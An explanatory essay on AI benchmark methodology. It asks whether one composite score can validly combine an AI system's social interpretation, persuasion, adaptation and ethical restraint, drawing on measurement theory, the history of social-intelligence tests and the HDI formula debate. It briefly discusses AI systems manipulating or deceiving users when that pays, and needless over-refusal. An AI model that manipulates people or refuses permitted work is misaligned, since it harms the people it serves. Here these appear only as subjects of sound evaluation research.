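# Can one composite score measure how persuasive, socially perceptive and ethical an AI system is?

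## What a composite score is and how to tell whether it is valid

A composite score, or index, is a single number calculated from several component scores using a stated formula. Economists and governments have long used composites to compare countries on things that no single statistic captures, such as competitiveness or sustainability. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 composites. People who test AI build them too. They give language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, a set of standard tests called benchmarks, then rank the models by their average results.

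Four social qualities invite the same treatment. Social interpretation means working out what other people think, feel, want or are about to do. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication. Adaptation means changing one's approach in response to what an interaction reveals. Ethical restraint means not using harmful or dishonest means even when they would work, and those means include manipulation: influence that works by deceiving people or by exploiting or bypassing their reasoning. If a tester scores each quality from 0 to 100, the simplest composite is a weighted average:

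S = w1·I + w2·P + w3·A + w4·E

Here I, P, A and E are the scores for interpretation, persuasion, adaptation and ethical restraint, and the four weights add up to 1. The formula is an illustration, since no published index appears to combine exactly these parts. Some benchmarks combine two of them. *PerSo* (2026), for instance, presents a model with a person who already holds a view and a message meant to change it. The model makes forecasts, which test how well it understands the person, and selects a response, which tests its social skill.

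### The case for a single number

A company may use an evaluation to choose between two customer-service systems, a regulator to set a threshold that keeps poor systems off the market, and a developer to check whether this month's version is better than last month's. The OECD handbook lists ease of reading and the tracking of progress over time among the advantages of composites. *Is Your AI System Ethical?*, an article in the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton, recommends a 16-cell "Prosocial AI Index" to companies for similar reasons. They can use it for due diligence before they sign a contract, and afterwards to check whether a system has drifted. But the article's own example somewhat weakens the case for a total, because it describes a system that does well on "Prosperity" and badly on "People" and "Planet", which a buyer would learn from the separate cells.

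Combining scores can also reduce random error. Classical test theory, which *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* summarises, treats any observed score as a true score plus random error. Independent errors partly cancel when averaged, so if each of the four components has a standard error of 3 points, their plain average has a standard error of 1.5.

The last argument for a composite score is that it makes the weighting public. Anyone who compares four scores and picks a system has weighted them somehow, usually in private. A formula states the weights openly, so other people can object to them, and they will. The OECD handbook quotes a 2004 account of two camps. "Aggregators" think a single summary figure captures something real and attracts attention, while "non-aggregators" would stop at a good set of separate indicators because they find the weighting arbitrary.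 Saisana and Tarantola (2002) adopt a definition that largely supports the non-aggregators' objection, since it says that the parts of a composite have no common meaningful unit and that there is no obvious way to weight them.

### A worked example

Suppose two systems have these scores.

| | Interpretation | Persuasion | Adaptation | Restraint | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
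| System A | 90 | 95 | 90 | 25 | 75.00 |
| System B | 70 | 65 | 70 | 90 | 73.75 |

System A scores 1.25 points higher overall. It leads by 20, 30 and 20 points on the first three components and trails by 65 on restraint, which leaves a net lead of 5 points to divide by four. When a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another, this is called compensation. Here it ranks a very capable persuader with little restraint above a decent persuader with much more. A weighted average always allows compensation. Other formulas limit it, such as a geometric mean or a floor (a minimum score on one component that the others can't make up for).

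System A's lead of 1.25 points could easily be chance, because the difference between the two totals has a standard error of about 2.1 points under the standard errors assumed above. The lead also depends on the weights. If restraint has weight w and the other three components share the rest equally, System A scores (1 − w) × 275/3 + 25w and System B scores (1 − w) × 205/3 + 90w. The two scores are equal when w = 70/265, or about 0.264. Equal weighting sets w at 0.25, so raising it by less than two percentage points puts System B ahead. At w = 0.4, System A scores 65 and System B scores 77.

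How much this happens depends on the scores. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking of 4,576 language models by their average score on six benchmarks and varied the benchmarks' weights at random. When the weights varied moderately, the top model changed 19% of the time. The model ranked first overall was 441st on the mathematics benchmark. Dropping one benchmark that nearly duplicated another moved the leader down to fourth, although the overall order changed little.

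*StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, is a counterexample. Its composite gives 70% of the weight to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. Doubling the weight on reliability, at the expense of business results, made only two of the seven models swap places, and counting business results alone left the ranking unchanged. This is because the models' reliability scores, estimated from the published totals, fall in almost the same order as their business scores, from roughly 0.85 for the leader to 0.65 for the model in last place. When the components rank systems in the same order, almost any weights produce the same ranking. Weights decide the ranking when a system is strong on one component and weak on another, which is the kind of system a buyer would want a score to identify.

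### Reflective and formative composites

Whether a composite's components should agree depends on the kind of composite. Using a reflective composite means assuming that a single underlying trait causes all the component scores. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* gives the example of several mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together because they all depend on the temperature, and pooling them gives a better estimate of it. In symbols, each component score is λη + ε, where η is the underlying trait, λ is how strongly that component responds to it, and ε is the component's own error.

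In a formative composite, by contrast, the parts make up the whole. An economic index, for example, summarises the state of an economy but does not cause it. Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant (2025) give two contrasting examples from medicine in *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs*. Every item in the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire, is meant to measure the severity of depression, so a researcher could replace one item with a similar one and still measure depression. The EQ-5D covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. On the formative reading, these together constitute health-related quality of life, so removing pain would change what the score measures.

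Reflective and formative composites need different evidence of validity. The components of a reflective composite should correlate, and if they don't, it is doubtful that they reflect a single trait. Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that formative indicators don't have to correlate, so internal consistency doesn't test their validity. A formative composite's validity depends on whether its parts cover the subject and whether someone can defend the weights, because changing the parts or the weights changes what the number means. Kruasom adds that a scoring rule can define a number exactly without showing that the number means anything.

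On the reflective reading of S, some general social competence would have to make a system good at reading people, persuading them, adapting to them and refraining from abusing them. That is plausible enough for the first three, but it is hard to see why it should hold for the fourth, since someone who reads people well is equally well placed to help them or to cheat them. The formative reading doesn't require such a trait, although the statistical argument for a total is then much weaker. Averaging still reduces random error, but it gives a more precise estimate only of a weighted sum that somebody chose, and the average hides System A's score of 25 on restraint.

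It is not always clear whether a composite is reflective or formative. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* concludes that its data are not enough to classify the index, and notes that some methodologists reject the rationale for formative measurement altogether. Still, researchers can test the reflective assumption. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) did so for HELM Safety, a leaderboard that reports one average over five safety benchmarks, by examining whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests lay behind the scores. On three of the four relevant datasets, nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left little to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, had usable results for 81 models on 398 prompts.

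Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to part of those results and used them to predict the rest. The best model with a single trait had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for a model with three correlated traits, one each for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. One trait was therefore too few even for refusing harmful requests, which is much narrower than ethical restraint. Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusion to this pool, which is small and has many closely related members.

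### Kinds of validity

None of the four qualities can be observed directly, so a tester must infer them from answers and conversations. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure. The term comes from *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which followed four years of work by a committee of the American Psychological Association on what test developers should investigate before they publish a test.

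*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts evidence of validity into types that apply easily to AI. A test has content validity if it covers the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to measure. A persuasion score based only on single written arguments would miss persuasion over a long conversation. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with a real outcome, measured either at the same time (concurrent) or later (predictive). For S, one might check whether systems with higher totals later draw fewer complaints from the people they talk to. Convergent validity means that the score correlates with other measures of the same quality. Discriminant validity means that the test is not merely measuring some other quality. With language models, the usual concern is that it measures general ability.

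Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked the last two on a large scale. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed across the two groups about as well as within each group, so the two labels may not stand for separate things. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, because a concept such as bias may have several dimensions. They also mention that the Apgar score for newborns is an exception to the pattern their method looks for, because it combines five signs that need not correlate.

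They also found that rankings on ethics benchmarks correlated more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. Scores on BBQ, a widely reported bias test, tracked reasoning more closely than they tracked other measures of bias. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. A restraint score with this problem would make S count ability twice.

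Many social benchmarks rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's conversations. Desai and colleagues also found that the use of an LLM judge predicted how similar two benchmarks' rankings were, and that once they accounted for it, sharing a concept added no predictive power. So if one judge graded all four components of S, the components might correlate because of the judge, and a reader could mistake that correlation for evidence of a single social trait.

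### Ability and disposition

Another, more basic difference among the components of S is that reading people, persuading them and adapting to them are largely abilities, things a system can do at its best, while restraint is a disposition, something a system tends to do. Researchers often call these capabilities and propensities. A tester can measure an ability by asking for the system's best effort, but to measure restraint, the tester has to leave a dishonest option open, make that option advantageous, and see whether the system takes it. A system with no restraint would still do well on a badly designed restraint test if it were too clumsy to deceive anyone.

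Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference mathematically. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success on a task only rises with ability. For a propensity, they multiply a rising curve by a falling one, so success is likely when the propensity is within a band and unlikely on either side of it. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average: $15, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both choose wrongly.

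Restraint, too, can plausibly be excessive. A system that declined to urge patients to take prescribed medicine, to avoid influencing them, would be no use to them. Desai and colleagues found a similar trade-off, in which models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on tests of needless refusal. The formula for S counts every extra point on restraint as a gain, which is right only if the restraint test already marks excessive caution as a failure.

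The components can also interfere with each other. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. If so, System B's modest 65 on persuasion may be partly due to the restraint that earned it a 90, and the formula would penalise System B for a quality it is supposed to reward. To avoid this, a persuasion test would have to exclude or penalise wins achieved through manipulation.

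Measuring capabilities and propensities separately seems useful. In experiments by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, the two together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since released materials for 28 propensities, including altruism and Machiavellianism, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They give each its own scale from −3 to +3. They keep even cooperativeness and competitiveness separate, because an agent can be high on both, as in team games.

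### How often benchmarks meet the standard

The broadest evidence on current practice comes from *Measuring what Matters*, a systematic review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025). The review began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model reduced them to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Using a fixed list of questions, the reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what its authors claimed. Two reviewers worked independently on a sample of 46 articles, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages that follow are therefore accurate to within a few percentage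 points at best.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. (The contested share is slightly above half when calculated from the raw counts in the review's appendix.) Harmlessness is one of the reviewers' examples, and ethical restraint would surely be another. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, so most scores were only indirect measures of the outcomes people care about. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest, readers could not tell whether a lead like System A's 1.25 points was real.

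Just over half of the reviewed papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid. Bean and colleagues set a low bar for this evidence, accepting even a suggestion that the benchmark's design better captured what users want. About a third of the papers (35.2%) compared their results with those of other benchmarks for something similar, which can provide evidence of convergent validity. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops at 2024, so we can't tell from it whether practice has improved since.

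Most of the articles (61.2%) described what they measured as a combination of sub-abilities, while 36.5% described it as a single whole. Of the benchmarks with sub-elements, 261 measured them separately and 46 did not, so the material for a profile (the component scores side by side, without a total) usually exists already. Bean and colleagues advise all benchmark builders to measure sub-elements separately. They say that combining several measures of the same concept can be useful when no single measure is adequate. That supports combining three tests of persuasion, but not adding a persuasion score to a restraint score.

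## Tests of human social intelligence since 1920

If a single trait makes people good at both reading others and dealing with them, a century of testing should have found it. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed such a trait, social intelligence, in 1920, alongside abstract intelligence (for ideas) and mechanical intelligence (for objects). He defined it as the ability to understand and manage other people and to act "wisely in human relations".

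This definition combines perception with conduct, but someone can see exactly why a colleague is upset and still say the wrong thing. Reviewing the field in *Social Intelligence*, Weis and Süß (2005) found only one later definition that included both. Other psychologists defined social intelligence by one or the other. Moss and Hunt wrote in 1927 of "the ability to get along with others", while Wedeck wrote in 1947 of judging feelings, moods and motives correctly. In *The implicit use of explicit conceptions of social intelligence*, Kosmitzki and John (1993) still saw little agreement about what the trait included.

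### The George Washington test

Fred Moss, who taught psychology at George Washington University, built one of the first broad tests of social intelligence. The university's 1,200 students took it in 1925. The Harvard Crimson (1925) reported that Moss wanted to know which of them were good mixers and would "get along in the world". Two years later, in Scientific American's *Are You Socially Intelligent?*, he and Hunt analysed the scores of 7,000 people.

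A later short form had five parts. Test takers looked for solutions to a social problem, picked out photographs of people they had studied earlier, and answered true-or-false questions about human behaviour. They also chose which of four mental states lay behind a statement and selected the best ending for a joke. None of the parts required them to interact with another person. *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (Weis, 2008) points out that Thorndike had wanted "a genuine situation with real persons".

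Weis and Süß report correlations of up to 0.70 between the George Washington test and verbal intelligence, so the two sets of scores shared up to about half their variance (0.70² = 0.49). They found no evidence that the test agreed with other indicators of social intelligence. In 1937, Thorndike's son Robert and S. Stein evaluated the attempts to measure social intelligence. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, cite Robert Thorndike on the early failure to separate social from general intelligence, which they think held back research for decades. By the 1960s Lee Cronbach, co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, thought the whole approach "fruitless".

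David Wechsler, whose intelligence scales for adults became a standard, denied that social intelligence was something separate to measure. *Reflections and New Perspectives on Face Cognition as a Specific Socio-Cognitive Ability* quotes his view that it "is just general intelligence applied to social situations".

The 0.70 correlation supports Wechsler's view less than it seems to. Almost any written test partly measures reading, so the correlation could come from a flaw in the test even if social intelligence exists as a separate trait. To distinguish a flawed test from a missing trait, psychologists needed tests with less text and a way to work out which tests measured the same ability.

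### How factor analysis works

Researchers use factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations between tests. If a single factor lies behind two tests and correlates at 0.8 with one and 0.6 with the other (these correlations are called loadings), the tests should correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If each test instead depends on its own factor, with the same loadings, and the two factors correlate at 0.5, the expected correlation drops to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Researchers compare predictions like these with the observed correlations. In exploratory factor analysis, they derive the factors from the data, while in confirmatory factor analysis, they state beforehand which tests belong to which factor and check how well that arrangement fits.

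Social and academic tests should load on the same factor if Wechsler was right, whereas the social tests should form their own factor if Thorndike was right. But a factor only summarises correlations, and tests can correlate because they share a format or because the same person filled in all the forms.

The psychologist J. P. Guilford tried to reduce the role of language. His 1967 model of the intellect had 120 separate abilities, 30 of them social, and he and Maureen O'Sullivan built tests for some of the social ones, mostly from photographs and cartoons. In one test, people choose the facial expression that fits best with three others. O'Sullivan and Guilford reported no substantial correlations with general ability. But Weis and Süß describe a 1991 study by Riggio and colleagues in which the four-part version of the battery loaded on the same factor as a vocabulary test. Weis also reports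 an objection from Paul Probst, who used the tests in Germany. A panel of experts had chosen the correct answers, but Probst argued that a face or cartoon without context can often mean several things, so the experts' agreement shows only that an answer is plausible. The battery is still in use, and *Perceptual Processing Speed, Social Intelligence and Football Refereeing Performance* used it in 2026.

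### Self-reports, ratings and observed behaviour

Psychologists who asked people about their own social skills easily got scores that differed from academic intelligence. Marlowe, for example, found correlations near zero in 1986. This is weak evidence for a separate ability, because people may be bad at judging themselves. Weis and Süß found that questionnaire answers did not agree with performance on social tests, and that personality traits explained much of what people said about themselves. They regard self-reports as better suited to measuring typical behaviour than the best a person can do.

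Other researchers studied social intelligence by watching people interact. In 1983, Ford and Tisak rated whether participants spoke effectively and responded appropriately to questions during an interview, and found a social factor distinct from academic intelligence. A year later, Frederiksen and colleagues had participants play a doctor interviewing a patient. Few of the correlations between their performance and academic ability were substantial, and some were negative, which Weis and Süß find odd for something psychologists want to call an intelligence. It is also unclear how far either result applies outside interviews. In 1990, Stricker and Rock combined several measures of social performance, whose correlations with one another ranged from −0.08 to 0.37.

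The choice of method can even create the factors. In 1990, Brown and Anthony collected self-ratings and peer ratings of social behaviour and personality, and added a test of general ability. Their analysis produced one factor for academic intelligence and two that reflected who had done the rating, one covering all the peer ratings and the other all the self-ratings.

### What separated from academic intelligence

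The usual remedy is a multitrait-multimethod design. Researchers measure each trait in several ways (say with text, pictures and video) and give each method its own factor in the statistical model to account for correlations due to format. Wong and colleagues used this design in 1995 to study academic intelligence, social perception and effective behaviour in a first conversation between a man and a woman. According to Weis and Süß, social perception correlated more strongly with academic intelligence (0.67) than with effective behaviour (0.54), the other half of Thorndike's definition.

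Weis and Süß (2007), in *Reviving the search for social intelligence*, tested 118 students on social understanding, social memory and social knowledge. The three formed separate factors that correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.50. Except for social memory, the factors generally had low correlations with academic intelligence.

Weis later wrote that these data also supported a general social factor above the other three. This support is weak, because one general factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Here, loadings of 0.73 for understanding, 0.61 for memory and 0.68 for knowledge reproduce the correlations among the three factors almost perfectly.

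Weis's dissertation came closer to what Thorndike had asked for. The research group followed real people for two or three days, recorded them in everyday situations and collected letters and emails from them. Test takers then judged what each person was feeling and thinking in a given scene, and how that person related to the others present. They scored well if their judgments were close to the person's own answers. Separate tasks tested how well people remembered details of social situations and how quickly they noticed cues such as eye contact. Weis gave the tests to 126 university students and then to a more varied sample of adults aged 23 to 40.

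| Correlation between factors | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Social understanding and academic reasoning | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Social memory and academic memory | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social understanding and social memory | 0.35 | 0.20 |

In both samples, social memory had more in common with ordinary memory than with social understanding. Some of it was still distinctively social, since the two social factors reappeared after Weis controlled for academic ability. But Weis found no general social factor in the adult sample.

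Conzelmann, Weis and Süß (2013) reached much the same result in *New Findings About Social Intelligence*. They gave the Magdeburg Test of Social Intelligence, which covers the same three abilities, to samples of 127 and 190 people. Social understanding was separate from academic intelligence, but social memory and social perception were related to it. The researchers found neither a general social factor nor a separate factor for social perception. The sample of 127 is so close in size to Weis's that the studies may share participants.

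So Wechsler seems to have been wrong about social understanding, although a low correlation with reasoning can't settle the matter, because a handwriting test would also correlate weakly with reasoning. Weis's understanding tasks measured something consistently in the adult sample (reliabilities of 0.75 to 0.85), but the scores did not agree as expected with those from an independent test of sensitivity to nonverbal cues. The evidence that social understanding differs from reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence about what it consists of.

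Bryan and Mayer's meta-analysis provides the broadest evidence, covering 87 studies and 24,627 participants. It compares abilities for reasoning about people with abilities for reasoning about things, such as numbers and shapes. The people-centred abilities are social, emotional and "personal" intelligence (reasoning about personality). Tests of these abilities correlated at 0.43 with one another and at 0.29 with the thing-centred tests, which supports a loosely related group of people-centred abilities. The thing-centred tests correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.74.

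Tests of social intelligence formed the weakest group among the people-centred tests. They correlated at 0.33 with one another and at only 0.23 with tests of emotional intelligence, no more strongly than with tests of numerical, spatial and abstract reasoning (0.22 to 0.30). Bryan and Mayer had corrected these figures upwards to allow for random error. The social tests had an average reliability of 0.63, so the corrected 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.21 between people's actual scores. If a tester averaged four tests that correlated at 0.21, only about half the variance in the average would reflect what the four had in common.

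### Ethics and Machiavellianism

*Social Intelligence and Nonverbal Communication* traces the term "social intelligence" to the philosopher John Dewey, who in 1909 connected it with the goal of moral education. Thorndike's word "wisely" can also include ethics. But the test builders mostly left ethics out. For example, none of the five parts of the George Washington test is about honesty or restraint.

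Other definitions of social intelligence include manipulating people. The encyclopedia entry *Intelligence, Social* describes the idea in the 1920s and 1930s as including the ability to manipulate other people's moods. Weis lists two later definitions, by Weinstein (1969) and Orlik (1978), that include manipulating people's responses. These authors may have meant influence in general, but their definitions would easily cover a successful swindler's skills too.

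Marlowe's questionnaire study is the main exception. It proposed "social interest", or concern for others, as one of four parts of social intelligence, but prosocial attitudes formed a factor separate from both social skills and empathy skills. This evidence is limited because it comes from self-reports.

Psychologists use "Machiavellianism" to mean a cynical view of other people combined with a readiness to manipulate them for one's own ends. It is an attitude, so a person can be highly Machiavellian and still read people badly. Weis and Süß say researchers should not confound social ability with Machiavellian views or with an interest in social life. On their account, willingness to exploit people affects how someone uses social understanding, and a test of that understanding can't reveal it. Conzelmann and colleagues' results fit this view, because performance on their social tasks was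 not systematically related to personality traits. But general personality questionnaires are a poor substitute for a test of exploitation, partly because people who exploit others have reason to hide it.

Nothing in the human evidence, then, suggests that good readers of people are especially scrupulous.

### From people to AI systems

The problems of test design apply almost unchanged to AI systems. Language models are very good with text, so a written test that depends on verbal ability as much as Moss's did would overstate their social intelligence. Using one LLM judge for every component raises the same problem that Brown and Anthony's rater factors show in human ratings.

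Scores also depend on the answer key. Weis scored the understanding tasks both against the filmed person's own answers and against the most common answers in the group. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.31 and 0.78, depending on the material. An AI benchmark that takes its correct answers from a panel of annotators may therefore rank systems differently from one that uses the answers of the person being judged. That person's answers can also be wrong, because people can misremember or misdescribe what they felt.

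The factors may not carry over to AI models. A correlation between two abilities describes how people differ, and it depends on which people are in the sample. Humans share a biology and grow up among other humans, while AI models differ in size, training data and the behaviour their developers have trained them to show, and many are closely related. Social understanding and reasoning could be nearly unrelated in German students and still be correlated across models, simply because larger models are better at both. Memory for names and faces, which varies a lot among people, may hardly vary among systems that can store every name they are given.

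A correct answer can also mean something different when it comes from a model rather than a person. When a person picks the right emotion for a stranger in a video, we can reasonably assume they worked it out from the scene, but a model's training data may have included the test or many like it.

*Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind*, written for researchers who want to build socially capable machines, discusses the problems of measuring social intelligence in humans. It reports a suggestion that these researchers should understand social intelligence in terms of the skills that successful interaction requires, such as noticing moods and knowing social rules. A tester could measure those skills in an AI system without first assuming that they add up to one trait.

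## The Human Development Index and the choice of formula

If no single trait underlies reading people, persuading them and treating them honestly, a score that combines these qualities has to be formative, meaning that its designers choose the parts and the formula and have to defend both. The Human Development Index (HDI) is the best-known composite of this kind, and economists have argued about its formula since it appeared.

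### How the index works

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the HDI, which combines health, education and income, since 1990. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, who launched the reports that contain it, wanted to move attention from national income to people's lives, and thought a simple composite was needed to convince politicians and the public. In *The HDI 2010*, Klugman, Rodriguez and Choi (2011) attribute the index's popularity to its simplicity.

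UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares Kuwait with Croatia. Kuwait's income per person was more than twice Croatia's, but Croatians lived three years longer and spent more time in school. A ranking by income alone would leave out lifespan and schooling. The HDI includes them, but a reader still needs the separate figures to see where Croatia does better.

Years and dollars can't be averaged directly, so UNDP first converts each measure to a scale from 0 to 1. It subtracts a fixed minimum from the country's value and divides the result by the difference between a fixed maximum and that minimum. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example.

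| | Minimum | Maximum | Benin in 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 20 | 85 | 60.8 | 0.628 |
| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | 10.4 | 0.578 |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | 3.2 | 0.213 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | $3,806 | 0.550 |

The education score is the simple average of the two schooling scores, 0.396. UNDP gives a reason for each limit. For example, the lower limit for life expectancy is 20 because no country in the twentieth century had a lower figure, and the upper limit of 18 years of schooling corresponds to a master's degree in most countries. Income above $75,000 adds nothing to the score, and nine countries exceeded that limit in 2023.

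UNDP uses the logarithm of income because it reasons that each extra dollar does less than the last to expand what people can do. Doubling a country's income therefore adds the same 0.105 to its income score whether it goes from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $10,000 to $20,000.

### The change of formula in 2010

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, which is their sum divided by three. That formula would give Benin 0.525. Since then UNDP has used the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and Benin gets 0.515. The geometric mean is never higher than the arithmetic mean, and the gap grows as the scores become more uneven. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would get 0.63 from the old formula and 0.43 from the new one.

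UNDP made the change because the arithmetic mean treats the components as perfect substitutes, so a gain in one always offsets an equal loss in another. Rodríguez, who was UNDP's head of research on the reports, defended the decision in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He gives the example of a country just out of an HIV epidemic, which should put more emphasis on health than before. Under the old formula, an extra year of life counted the same however short people's lives were.

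### Ravallion's objection

Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, agreed that perfect substitution was a dubious feature of the old index, but he objected to the formula that replaced it. Any formula that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep the total unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated this price for each country. It was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest price was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while the highest average income was only 460 times the lowest. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year and raised their incomes by 52 cents a year would have raised the country's score.

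The formula shows where these numbers come from. Let L be life expectancy and Y income per person. For small changes, and with today's limits, the price of a year of life is:

- arithmetic mean: Y × ln(750) / 65
- geometric mean: Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

For Benin, these come to about $388 and $340. The difference is modest because Benin's income is well above the $100 minimum. As income approaches the minimum, ln(Y/100) approaches zero, and so does the price of a year of life. Zimbabwe was an extreme case, as Ravallion acknowledged, but the next lowest price, Liberia's, was still only $5.51. Switching to the geometric mean lowered the price in all but eight of the 169 countries. By contrast, Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

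Rodríguez replied that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning people's ability to lead lives they have reason to value, and was never meant to measure welfare. On this view, the 17,000-fold gap mostly reflects how little an extra dollar adds to capabilities in a rich country, rather than the worth of a life. He also thought the new formula made little practical difference. It put sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI at 62.3% of the world's, compared with 64.1% under the old one.

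In his rejoinder, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Ravallion (2010) pointed out that substitution is entirely a matter of trade-offs, so UNDP could hardly change the formula to fix substitution and then call the trade-offs irrelevant. He also showed that the weight on longevity itself had fallen in poor countries, which the treatment of income can't explain. In Benin, for example, an extra year of life adds 0.0051 to the HDI under the arithmetic mean but 0.0042 under the geometric mean, because the geometric mean multiplies the gain in health by low scores for education and income.

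Ravallion seems to have the stronger argument. Governments do use the HDI to judge whether they are making progress, and anyone who uses it that way accepts its trade-offs, whatever the index is called. But the index he preferred, which was devised by the economist Satya Chakravarty and also limits substitution, has problems too. Zambrano (2017) found in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produce less sensible rankings.

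### The geometric mean applied to AI systems

The same change of formula reverses the ranking of System A, the very capable persuader with little restraint, and System B, which is more scrupulous. The geometric mean of four components is the fourth root of their product, so System A scores (90 × 95 × 90 × 25)^(1/4), or about 66.2, and System B scores about 73.2.

The geometric mean makes it harder for high scores to offset a low one, but they still can. A third system, C, with perfect scores for interpretation, persuasion and adaptation but only 30 for restraint, scores about 74.0, more than System B.

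Ravallion's question about trade-offs also applies here. Under the plain average, one point of restraint is always worth one point of persuasion. Under the geometric mean with equal weights, the number of persuasion points it is worth equals the persuasion score divided by the restraint score. For System A that is 95/25, or 3.8, so its developer has a strong incentive to work on restraint. For System B it is 65/90, or about 0.72, so its developer could raise the total by giving up a point of restraint for a point of persuasion, which a tester who chose the geometric mean to protect restraint would probably not expect.

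The geometric mean also depends heavily on where zero is. Suppose the tester switches to an easier restraint test and both systems gain 10 points. System A's lead under the plain average stays at 1.25 points, but System B's lead under the geometric mean shrinks from 6.9 points to 3.1, although neither system has changed. UNDP can cite historical evidence for setting zero on its life expectancy scale at 20 years, but it is hard to say what would count as zero restraint.

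### Penalties and floors

The Mazziotta–Pareto index, developed by the statisticians Matteo Mazziotta and Adriano Pareto, subtracts a penalty for unbalanced scores from the arithmetic mean. For a system whose component scores have mean M and variance V (the average squared distance from M), the result is M − V/M. The full method first puts the components on a common scale, but the table below applies the formula directly to the scores from 0 to 100.

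| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mazziotta–Pareto | Floor of 50 on restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 75.0 | 66.2 | 63.8 | excluded |
| System B | 73.75 | 73.2 | 72.5 | passes |
| System C | 82.5 | 74.0 | 71.4 | excluded |

The penalty puts System B narrowly ahead of the other two. If System C had scored 32 for restraint instead of 30, it would be ahead of System B by no more than a tenth of a point. The penalty also applies to imbalance in either direction, so the total for a system with 40 on each of the three abilities would fall from 43.6 to 42.7 if its restraint improved from 90 to 100. It makes no sense in this setting to penalize a system because its restraint exceeds its abilities.

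A floor addresses compensation directly. With a minimum of 50 for restraint, Systems A and C are excluded, however persuasive they are. The choice of 50 is hard to justify. If the restraint score has a standard error of 3 points, a system whose true score is 52 will fall below the floor about one time in four. A floor also treats scores of 49 and 51 as different in kind, a distinction the test may not support.

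The HDI also has cut-offs, but they only sort countries into categories. India's score rose from 0.699 to 0.700 in the latest data, which moved the country from "medium" to "high" human development while its rank stayed at 127th of 193, as Makhana Mornings' *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reported. UNDP calculated the cut-offs in 2014 from the quartiles of each component across countries, averaged over 2004 to 2013, and has kept them since. This method is reasonable for sorting countries, but a floor on restraint set the same way could let a manipulative system pass if most systems in the reference group were manipulative. A floor on restraint has to come from evidence about harm, such as the score below which systems start to deceive their users.

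### Weights and sensitivity checks

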